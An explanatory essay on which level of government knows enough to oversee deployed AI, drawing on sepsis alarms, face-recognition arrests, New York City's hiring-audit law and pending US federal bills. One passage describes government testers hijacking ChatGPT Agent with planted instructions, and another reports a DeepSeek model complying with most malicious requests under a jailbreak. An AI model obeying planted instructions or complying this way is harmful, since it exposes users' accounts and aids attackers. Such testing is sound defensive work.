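# Which level of government has the knowledge needed to oversee deployed AI

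## What an overseer of deployed AI needs to know

Overseeing deployed AI means finding out whether AI systems in real use are harming people, and getting the systems corrected if they are. A deployed system already does its job, such as advising doctors or driving taxis, rather than still being built or tested by its makers. The developer builds the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital, police force or robotaxi operator, puts it to use. Governments oversee both, from city governments up to international bodies. How they should divide the work is partly a matter of law and politics, but it also depends on which of them knows enough to do it, and there is evidence about that.

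A hospital alarm for sepsis shows how knowledge of a single failure ends up scattered. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and doctors have to catch it early. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Houston's county hospitals switched the model on in December 2022. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the 2023 records. Of 5,433 emergency visits that involved sepsis, 3,180 produced no alert. In half of the remaining visits, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

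A doctor on shift could know that one patient had sepsis and that Epic's sepsis model had not raised an alert. The hospital system could count such cases once someone compared the alerts with patient records. Epic knew how it had built the model. A national agency could have compared the model's results in Houston with those in other places if the hospitals had sent them.

### Five questions

An overseer has to answer five questions about a case like this, and each calls for its own kind of knowledge.

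1. Did something go wrong? That takes context knowledge: familiarity with the place, the people and the practices around the system.
2. Did the AI cause it? This is attribution, which means establishing that the system, and not something else, did the harm.
3. How often does it happen, out of how many uses? The number of uses is the exposure, and without it there is no rate.
4. Why does the system do it? That takes design knowledge, of how the developer built, tested and changed the system.
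5. Did the fix work? That takes follow-up: someone has to go back and measure again.

An overseer needs to know the context in which an AI tool is used, because an outsider can't see when an alarm fails to sound and can be misled by the alarms that do. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, so a log of alerts sent would have made the tool look more widely used than it was. Patients also differ between hospitals, and the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse results in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions at once.

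Attributing harm to the alert is harder than it looks from the Houston numbers. Doctors there treated the patients the alert had missed, and Ostermayer and colleagues could not assess whether the alert's timing affected patients' outcomes. To attribute a death to a missed alert, one would have to show that a working alert would have made the doctor act sooner. Alerts can also affect which patients are counted as having sepsis, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers later rely partly on those orders to decide that a patient had sepsis.

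The figure of 3,180 means little without that year's totals of 5,433 sepsis cases and 145,885 emergency visits. Even with those totals, the overseer has to choose whether to evaluate the model per hospital stay or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the newer version of Epic's model on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect sorting. The model scored 0.86 per hospital stay but only 0.62 per prediction, with roughly 24 false alerts for every true one at the prediction level.

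The original model did badly because of how it was trained. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to recognise patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. When Michigan's researchers removed the scores that came after a clinician had intervened, the result fell to 63%, against the 76 to 83% that Epic had reported. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently, and he did not accuse Epic of a wrong analysis. His explanation shows that outsiders can sometimes acquire design knowledge if they learn enough about the method.

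Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It beat the old version at every site, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. But the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, and at that setting only 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study did not test whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 health care organisations were using the new model while more than 100 still ran the original. An overseer who assumed that every organisation had updated would have been wrong about more than half of them.

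### Levels of government, and what it takes to use knowledge

A local body is a city, county, school district, police force or local health office. A state body is an authority of a US state, or of a province or region elsewhere. It has more legal power than a city and sees local conditions more closely than the national government does. National agencies include the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. International bodies range from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly rich countries that gathers data and drafts common definitions, to the European Union, which resembles a national regulator in that its laws bind its members directly.

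Knowledge, the legal power to demand it and staff who can make sense of it are separate things, and an overseer at any of these levels may have one without the others. US law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from device regulation, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes how the FDA revised its guidance on that exclusion in January 2026. Time-critical alarms, including sepsis alerts, are still regulated, according to the training provider CITI Program. The FDA therefore claims authority over these alerts, but the independent measurements from Houston, Michigan and the four health systems came from hospitals and universities. Houston's county hospitals held the records but, as customers, could not compel Epic to open up a proprietary model.

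Staff may be the scarcest of the three. The Houston study was possible partly because the county's hospital system has its own data science department, and several of its members helped write the study. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. National agencies also struggle with staffing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government report that drew on three workshops and 87 papers, lists hiring and training AI experts as a barrier and cites earlier work that found many federal agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms. The report also finds that developers and the firms that host models have only partial information about what happens after release. It adds that what to watch for depends heavily on the particular use, which makes it difficult for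 any central office to write one checklist.

### Why raw counts mislead

The easiest information for a government to collect is a count of incidents, meaning events in which a deployed system caused harm or nearly did. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists four problems with such counts. Analysts have no standard way to decide what to count. The counts don't distinguish a system that has become more harmful from one that more people use. Readers take missing data to mean that no harm occurred. Totals also vary with the habits of the people reporting incidents.

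Much of the difficulty in counting AI harms arises before the counting starts. For a harm to enter a public database, someone must detect it, recognise the AI's part in it, record it and pass the record on. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. Under-reporting is the loss of cases at any of these steps. Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking victims tend to get through, while an alarm that stays quiet in a county emergency room is unlikely to be recorded.

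A recorded count is thus the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harm per use × share of harms that reach the record

Suppose a system causes 100 recorded incidents in a million uses one year and 200 in three million uses the next. Recorded incidents have doubled, but use has tripled, so the recorded rate has fallen by a third, from 100 per million uses to about 67. The actual rate of harm has fallen by the same proportion only if the same share of harms was recorded in both years. If one harm in five was recorded in the first year and one in ten in the second, there were 500 harms in the first year and 2,000 in the second, and the rate rose by a third, from 500 per million uses to about 667.

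American driverless cars come close to the first version of this example. The national road-safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of them for property damage. They estimate that the cars' mileage grew about 3.3-fold over the same period, so reports per million miles fell from around 9.4 to 5.4. The crash counts came from the regulator, but the mileage estimates had to rely on an industry association's annual totals and on milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. A city where the fleet is expanding may correctly report more crashes every month, but it could not tell from its own count whether the cars were getting safer.

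Counts are even less reliable for harms that nobody is obliged to report. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a public monitor that draws on a news service processing over 150,000 articles a day. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. By extending OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots, they estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. That estimate is rough, but no plausible correction would bring it near the monitor's counts.

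### What counts as an incident

Definitions determine which events anyone has to report, and so what each level of government learns. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD uses "incident" only for events that caused actual harm and "hazard" for events that could have led to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which volunteers submit news stories and other documents, includes both alleged harms and near harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and shows that legal ones are narrower.

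| Definition | What it covers | Near misses | Who gets the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Listed separately, as hazards | The public |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Included | The public |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Excluded | National authorities and the EU's AI Office |
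| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Catastrophic harm, or death or injury through stolen model weights or loss of control, for the most advanced models only | A few, such as a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | The state's emergency services office |

Each reporting system in the table would handle Houston's silent alerts differently. The AI Incident Database could record them as near harms if somebody submitted them. A law like the EU's would require a report only if a patient had died or suffered serious harm and someone had connected that outcome to the software. California's law, whose definition New York has since adopted, would not cover them, so a state office relying on it would learn nothing about hospital alarms. Neither law directs reports to a city or county.

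The definitions also don't settle how to count a failure that repeats. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether the same fault, recurring across many people or deployments, is one incident or many, so the Houston alerts could count as one incident or 3,180. A count would also miss much of what an overseer needs to act, because the cause is often unclear when the report goes in. For that reason CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent investigative agency to look for facts that nobody could see at the time of reporting.

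### Where the views part

There are four views on who knows enough to oversee deployed AI. The first favours local and state bodies, because they are close to the people and places where harm occurs. The second favours national agencies, which can compare many places and compel companies to answer. The third favours international bodies, because the same product is used in many countries at once. The fourth is that companies hold the logs and designs, and that no government at any level has the knowledge.

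Much of the disagreement is about three factual questions: whether people on the spot can tell that the product caused the harm, whether pooling reports reveals problems that no one could see from a single place, and whether higher levels of government act on what local bodies report to them. Oversight of AI is too new to have much of a record on any of these, but older fields have one. Drug safety bears most directly on the first question, food safety on the second, and traffic enforcement on the third.

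## The case for local and state overseers

The case for local oversight goes back to *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay about central planning in which the economist Friedrich Hayek asked how a society can use facts that no single person holds. Experts can write down general rules and pass them on, but much useful knowledge concerns what Hayek called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipping agent's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Almost everyone knows something like this that nobody else does, and it goes to waste unless that person can act on it.

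Hayek argued that local facts reach a central planner as statistics, and that a statistician can only add cases up by ignoring the differences between them. Decisions often depend on those differences. For instance, a national total of sepsis alerts would count an alert that sent a doctor running to the bedside together with one that a nurse dismissed as another false alarm. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

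Hayek's "The Use of Knowledge in Society" only partly supports oversight by city governments. Its "man on the spot" was a trader or a manager, and to a nurse the county health department is also a distant office, though nearer than Washington. Hayek also conceded that local facts alone are not enough to decide well. In an economy, prices supply the missing information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere cut back without knowing why. AI harms have no equivalent signal. When Epic's alarm stayed silent for thousands of patients in Houston, nothing like a price change alerted hospitals in other counties, so local overseers would need some other way to learn what happens elsewhere.

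### The lowest capable level

Economists later turned the intuition into a rule for dividing work between governments. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) state the rule in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They write that a matter belongs to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own decisions. The economist Wallace Oates set out a similar rule in 1972, in work on which government should provide which public services.

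Local rules are valuable because they fit. Suppose two places would ideally set some limit at *a* and at *b*, and the harm from a poor fit grows with the square of the distance from the ideal. A single limit for both does best halfway between them, which still leaves

loss from a common rule = (a − b)² ÷ 2

Separate local rules avoid the harm done by a single rule that fits some places poorly. But each government ignores the harm its rules cause in neighboring places, and companies have to comply with more than one set of rules. Local rules are better when a single rule's poor fit would do more harm than these two problems combined.

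The sepsis alarm illustrates both sides of the rule. In the test by Wong and colleagues, the alarm caught 60% of cases at a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and at a threshold of 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A common threshold of 30 would miss more than 40% of cases in Michigan, while in Atlanta it would catch more than 60% but cause more false alarms. Michigan's choice of threshold doesn't affect patients in Atlanta, so under the rule the hospital makes that decision. Epic's design of the underlying model affects patients in every state, and no single state bears all the effects. Fu and Phillips-Robins similarly would leave uses such as mortgage screening, housing and insurance largely to the states, and they see the strongest case for national rules in the development of general-purpose models.

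Another reason for local rules is that people in different places want different things. Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026) opens with Portland, Oregon, whose city code restricts private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, with exceptions such as unlocking a personal device. That decision depended on what residents would accept, which a city council is well placed to know, and didn't require knowing the software's error rates. But a city that understands its residents' wishes may still know little about how the software fails.

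### The argument in premises

The part of the argument that concerns knowledge comes down to three premises.

1. Whether an AI system does harm depends on the setting in which people use it.
2. People in that setting notice the harm first.
3. They have more reason to act on it than anyone further away.

If all three hold, the authority closest to the setting should do the overseeing.

Present-day defenders rely on different premises. Larry Medsker and Jeremy Epstein, both former chairs of a US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, argue mostly from the setting in which AI is used. In StateScoop's *Congress must preserve state authority in AI governance*, they point out that software for planning bike lanes or spotting potholes has to suit local conditions, and that states, being closer, can act quickly. They also warn that vendors sell untested systems to officials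 who may lack the skill to tell good products from hype. They mean this as a reason to let states write their own safeguards, but they are also admitting that these officials may not know what they are buying.

David Beier, once Vice President Al Gore's domestic policy adviser, argues in The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* that state utility commissions and environmental agencies already know how to deal with the data centres that run AI. His reason is that they have managed electricity and water for decades. They do have that expertise, but it concerns the buildings and gives a utility commission no particular insight into whether a hiring tool rejects the wrong people.

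The best historical example of states having reason to act is mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis. Domenic Powell, a fellow in administrative law, recounts in The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism* that state regulators saw abusive lending in their own states and tried to stop it. The national banking regulator then barred them from enforcing their rules against nationally chartered banks, which were major funders of the companies making subprime loans. Illinois's former attorney general later told the official inquiry that this regulator had been zealous in blocking the states and lax in protecting consumers. The example is weaker than it looks, because many subprime lenders were independent mortgage companies that the states themselves licensed. Still, states noticed the abuses early, and Congress afterwards limited the regulator's power to override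 them. Powell adds that a Senate committee defended state consumer laws at the time partly as a source of information for national lawmakers.

### Hospitals that tested their own alarm

The most-cited AI evidence that the setting matters comes from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's first sepsis model with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those, about two thirds. It flagged 18% of all stays, and only about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. The alarm was meant to catch patients whom doctors had overlooked. It picked out 183 patients with sepsis who had not received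 timely antibiotics, or 7% of the sepsis cases.

Those figures don't describe Epic's second version, which a hospital can tune on its own past patients, as all four health systems in the 2026 test did. Wong and colleagues found that results after tuning were still weaker at the two systems that consisted of a single specialist referral hospital than at the two that included community or safety-net hospitals. Epic also advises against relying on a score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count has come back. At Michigan 30% of sepsis patients fell into that gap, against 10% at Emory. How fast a hospital draws blood and runs the test depends on its staff, its laboratory and how busy it is. A charge nurse could probably have told Epic's engineers about these conditions, which they could not learn from the model's design.

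Most hospitals have no research team to measure any of this. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals were therefore using models whose accuracy they had not checked locally. Hospitals with higher profit margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test. A hospital's access to its own patients lets it test a model, but whether it does so seems to depend on money and skilled staff.

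Hospital records show that the same product can do well in one hospital and badly in another, which supports the first premise. They don't show that the surrounding city or county government knows anything about how the product performs there. Hospitals are the deployers, and a county health office has no automatic access to their alert logs. Michigan's findings came from university researchers with access to the hospital's own data. Houston's public hospital system is the closest thing to a local government in this evidence, and it had no power over other hospitals. The hospital studies therefore support requiring deployers to test and report, but they offer almost no evidence on whether the reports should go to a county, a state or a national agency.

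### Arrests after face-recognition matches

When police use face recognition, the deployer is part of local government. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurry frame from the shop's security video to an old driver's licence photo of Williams. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a set of photos. Police held him for about 30 hours.

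Williams knew at once that the match was wrong, so his case clearly fits the premise that people in the setting notice errors first. Getting the mistake corrected was harder, because the officials closest to him had made it, and they had a case to close and then a lawsuit to defend. The city settled in 2024, more than four years after the arrest. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, says that the settlement bars Detroit police from arresting anyone based solely on a face-recognition result or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. The city also agreed to review its earlier cases, back to 2017.

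Detroit's new rules are good evidence that a city can learn from its own errors. They also show that being close to a problem gives officials a reason to act only when they aren't at fault. Local bodies have a clearer motive when the system belongs to someone else, as when Austin's school district reported Waymo's cars for passing stopped school buses.

Journalists uncovered the pattern across cities. In January 2025 *The Washington Post* counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches. It also found 15 police departments in 12 states that had arrested people on a match without independent evidence tying them to the crime. Eight is certainly an undercount, since people can only contest a match they know about, and a rate can't be calculated without the number of searches.

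### Utah's staged trial

A state can make a company's permission to operate depend on producing evidence, so it need not wait for something to go wrong. Medsker and Epstein mention that states already run "sandboxes", in which a regulator relaxes some rules for a limited test. Utah's newest example began on October 5, 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a Nolla Health system that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then review each decision after it is made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

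The design gives Utah a known number of uses to divide the errors by, which an incident database lacks. If the reviewers find no bad prescription among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of cases. After 500 clean cases, the ceiling falls to about 0.6%. A dangerous error that strikes one patient in 10,000 would very likely not appear among so few patients. Reviewing prescriptions also catches different failures than following up with patients does. A doctor reading the file can spot the wrong cream, but not a bad skin reaction that shows up later at home.

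Acne creams are a sensible place to start, because mistakes are mostly mild and reversible. Utah has also let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, where a missed drug interaction could do more damage. What one state learns this way helps the other 49 only if it publishes the results in a form they can use.

### Harms that the victim cannot see

The main objection to relying on local overseers is that they tend to hear of problems through complaints, and people don't complain about what they can't see. A man wrongly jailed for theft knows he is innocent, but a job applicant screened out by software knows only that no interview came. To find out whether the software favours men over women, the applicant would need the results of hundreds of other applicants. New York City's experience has tested this objection.

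New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 5, 2023. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* sets out employers' duties, which include publishing a summary of the audit and telling candidates that they use the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

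The required audit measures a harm that no individual can see. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected most often. If a tool passes 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and relies on publication to put pressure on employers.

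The weak point of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, is that the employer decides whether the law applies. DLA Piper explains that under the city's rules a tool counts only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human judgment. A company whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it owes no audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law and how many had lawfully decided that it didn't cover them.

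In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the law's first two years of enforcement. DCWP had received two complaints in that time, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. Part of the reason was that complaints made through the city's 311 helpline often didn't reach DCWP. When the Comptroller's staff called the helpline posing as complainants, 75% of the calls never got there. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the helpline told one of these callers to take the complaint to the employer.

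DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. DCWP has not established that each one broke the law. But the sample was also flattering, because it left out employers that had published nothing, which are the ones a complaint system would most need to find.

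DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than follow up complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. According to Timko and Schmidt, it turned down research into why so few people complain, a process for finding violations without a complaint, and full investigation of the potential violations that the state had identified. So the agency took the small number of complaints as reassurance but declined to check whether violations were going unreported.

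Defenders of local oversight can fairly answer much of this by arguing that the city had access to the knowledge it needed, but DCWP was too thinly staffed, or too passive, to use it. The state's auditors found the problems in documents that anyone could read. DCWP had a written procedure for investigating such cases and could have consulted technical experts in another city office, but it used neither. In 2024 it was handling thousands of complaints with a staff of 40, according to Documented's *Mamdani's Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency*, and the mayor has since pledged 180 more positions over three years. Defenders can add that if the city had waited for Congress, there would have been no published audits to criticize. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) presents the law as an example of cities and states acting alone because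 no broad national law exists.

The agency's current commissioner, Sam Levine, goes further and grants the objection. In *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI* (2026), Levine compares today's shoppers with the Jewish women of the Lower East Side who boycotted kosher butchers in 1902. The women could organise because everyone saw the same price. An app can now show each customer a different price: "The company sees everyone while each of us sees only ourselves." An agency that believes this can't just wait for complaints. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that DCWP has a new research and analytics division and counts algorithmic decision-making among its priorities. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, which could give the city the records of every candidate a tool has scored.

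That would be a real improvement, though it is too early to say whether the agency will use the power on hiring tools. The city may not know about all of its own AI systems, which is a reason for caution. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors criticised the city for relying on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use. City officials answered that their latest inventory lists a record number of tools.

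When DCWP subpoenas an employer's database, its knowledge comes from legal power and skilled analysts, and being close to the applicants adds little. A national agency with the same power could examine the same vendor's tool in every city where employers use it, while New York's law covers only hiring and promotion in New York.

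## The case for national overseers

AI developers usually sell the same design everywhere. Every hospital that used Epic's first sepsis model, for example, got the same flaw from the model's training. Researchers in Houston and Michigan could measure the results, but they couldn't order Epic to fix the model. Supporters of national oversight conclude that the overseer should be able to examine the design and require one correction for the whole country.

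Supporters of national oversight also point to the shortage of experts. Testing an advanced model takes people who understand machine learning, computer security and, for some tests, biology or nuclear physics. Federal agencies already struggle to hire AI specialists, and a county would find it harder. A test also takes the same work however many places use the result. If a competent team needed 40 people, 50 state teams would employ 2,000 to answer questions that one team could answer for all of them. They also argue that only a national government can test models before release, read classified information and make every company keep the same records.

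In Congress, the sponsors of national legislation mostly argue for uniform rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports their aim of avoiding a patchwork of state rules, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spoke of giving developers clear rules. That argument doesn't bear on which level of government knows most, because fifty sets of rules might be expensive for companies even if every state had the knowledge it needed. The office of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has worked with Obernolte, came closer to an argument about knowledge. In a document quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it argued that standards for transparency and audits "can be better implemented at the federal level".

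### What national institutes can test

The United States and Britain each have a government institute that tests AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the British science ministry. Neither can force a company to hand over a model, but developers agree to give them access, sometimes before release. The institutes can also test models that anyone can download. They mostly look for dangers to national security, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

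OpenAI described one such arrangement in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI's testers studied ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user, and found two security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The testers combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants text that gives the AI new instructions, and the attack worked about half the time. It let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

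The British testers tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave them versions with some protections switched off and let them read the reasoning of its safety monitor. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. A county government could not have got that access. But the published account is OpenAI's own, and the company decided what the testers could see.

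CAISI needed no permission to evaluate models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in 2025, because anyone can download them. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A strong university group could have run the same test, but a city whose offices used the model almost certainly could not have.

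Classified information provides a stronger argument for national oversight. A developer can't easily judge whether an answer about nuclear physics would help someone build a bomb, because much of the necessary knowledge is secret. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's warheads, on a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary ones. The agency's experts knew which signs to look for, and no state office could have supplied that knowledge.

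All of these tests measure what a model will do when an expert pushes it to its limits. They don't measure how many people it harms, and they reveal little about the schools, hospital wards and police stations where people use it.

### Building for the nation, use for the states

Many on this side would therefore have the national government oversee how companies build models and have states oversee how people and organisations use them. Fu and Phillips-Robins lean toward this division in their Carnegie paper, and Obernolte and Trahan tried to write it into law.

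The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was released as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call, it would have overridden, or preempted, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, while leaving laws on use and deployment alone. Trahan's office said the affected laws included a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. It described California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most advanced models as "federalized", with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce the national standards. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would also have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce.

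Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports objections to the draft bill from industry, civil society and labour groups. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a federal minimum for state laws into a maximum. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a national framework for the most advanced systems, but advised Congress not to pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption of state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers.

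Obernolte's next bill was narrower. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23 with Trahan among the cosponsors, covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It would give the national government several new sources of knowledge:

- Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.
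- The biggest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to open their unredacted records to a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Under the July bill, state attorneys general could sign up to receive the incident reports and could sue developers who broke the reporting rules. In return, states and cities could no longer place new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, or incident reports. The bill drops the three-year limit. It mainly takes away the states' power to demand information. It doesn't clearly stop a state from setting a rule about training, though a court might interpret it as doing so.

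Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, but not yet the full text, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think this could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

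A rival bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go further on testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Department of Energy would test the most powerful models and developers could not release them without taking part. That would give a national body the compulsory access that CAISI lacks. The bill hasn't become law either.

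The White House has acted without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A June 1, 2026 order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*) set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, so an agency learns only what a company chooses to share. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan 2026) reported that later that month the administration was offering Congress national laws on children's online safety, digital replicas and age verification in exchange for blocking state AI laws.

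### A chatbot and a teenager

Dividing oversight between building and use works fairly well for a hospital alarm, where Epic builds the model and the hospital sets the threshold. It works less well when one company does both. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that the company's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation gets longer.

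That weakness comes from how OpenAI trained the model, so it belongs to development. Whether the company checks a user's age, alerts a parent or ends a conversation counts as use. A state trying to prevent another such death would probably want to regulate both, but under the June draft's wording, a rule about training would have been open to challenge as a law on development.

The July bill handles the problem with an exception. States could still pass laws to protect minors from harms that arise from using AI systems, and this exception, unlike the one for laws on use in general, doesn't exclude duties on developers. The results depend heavily on the victim's age, as a plain reading of the bill's text suggests:

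| What a state might require | Likely position under the July 2026 bill |
|---|---|
| Chatbot companies must verify ages and offer parental controls | Allowed; the bill names both |
| Developers must report serious harm to a minor to the state | Probably allowed, under the exception for minors |
| Developers must report the same harm to an adult | Doubtful; the bill bars state rules on reporting "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" |
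| Developers must show state auditors their tests for catastrophic risk | Barred |

The third row is arguable, because the heading above those words refers to frontier AI and a court could read them as covering only catastrophic harm. Still, a state might be able to ask about a 17-year-old but not about a 19-year-old who had the same conversation with the same model.

Nobody would have to tell the Commerce Department about either of them. Like California's law, the bill limits "critical safety incidents" mostly to stolen models, loss of control and catastrophes. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so neither one teenager's death nor a thousand separate deaths would qualify. The national government could therefore order experts to examine the model but would have no case to prompt it, while the state had the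 case but perhaps nobody able to examine the model. The bill gives reports to state attorneys general who ask for them, but it creates no channel for states to send their own cases to the national government.

### Objections and replies

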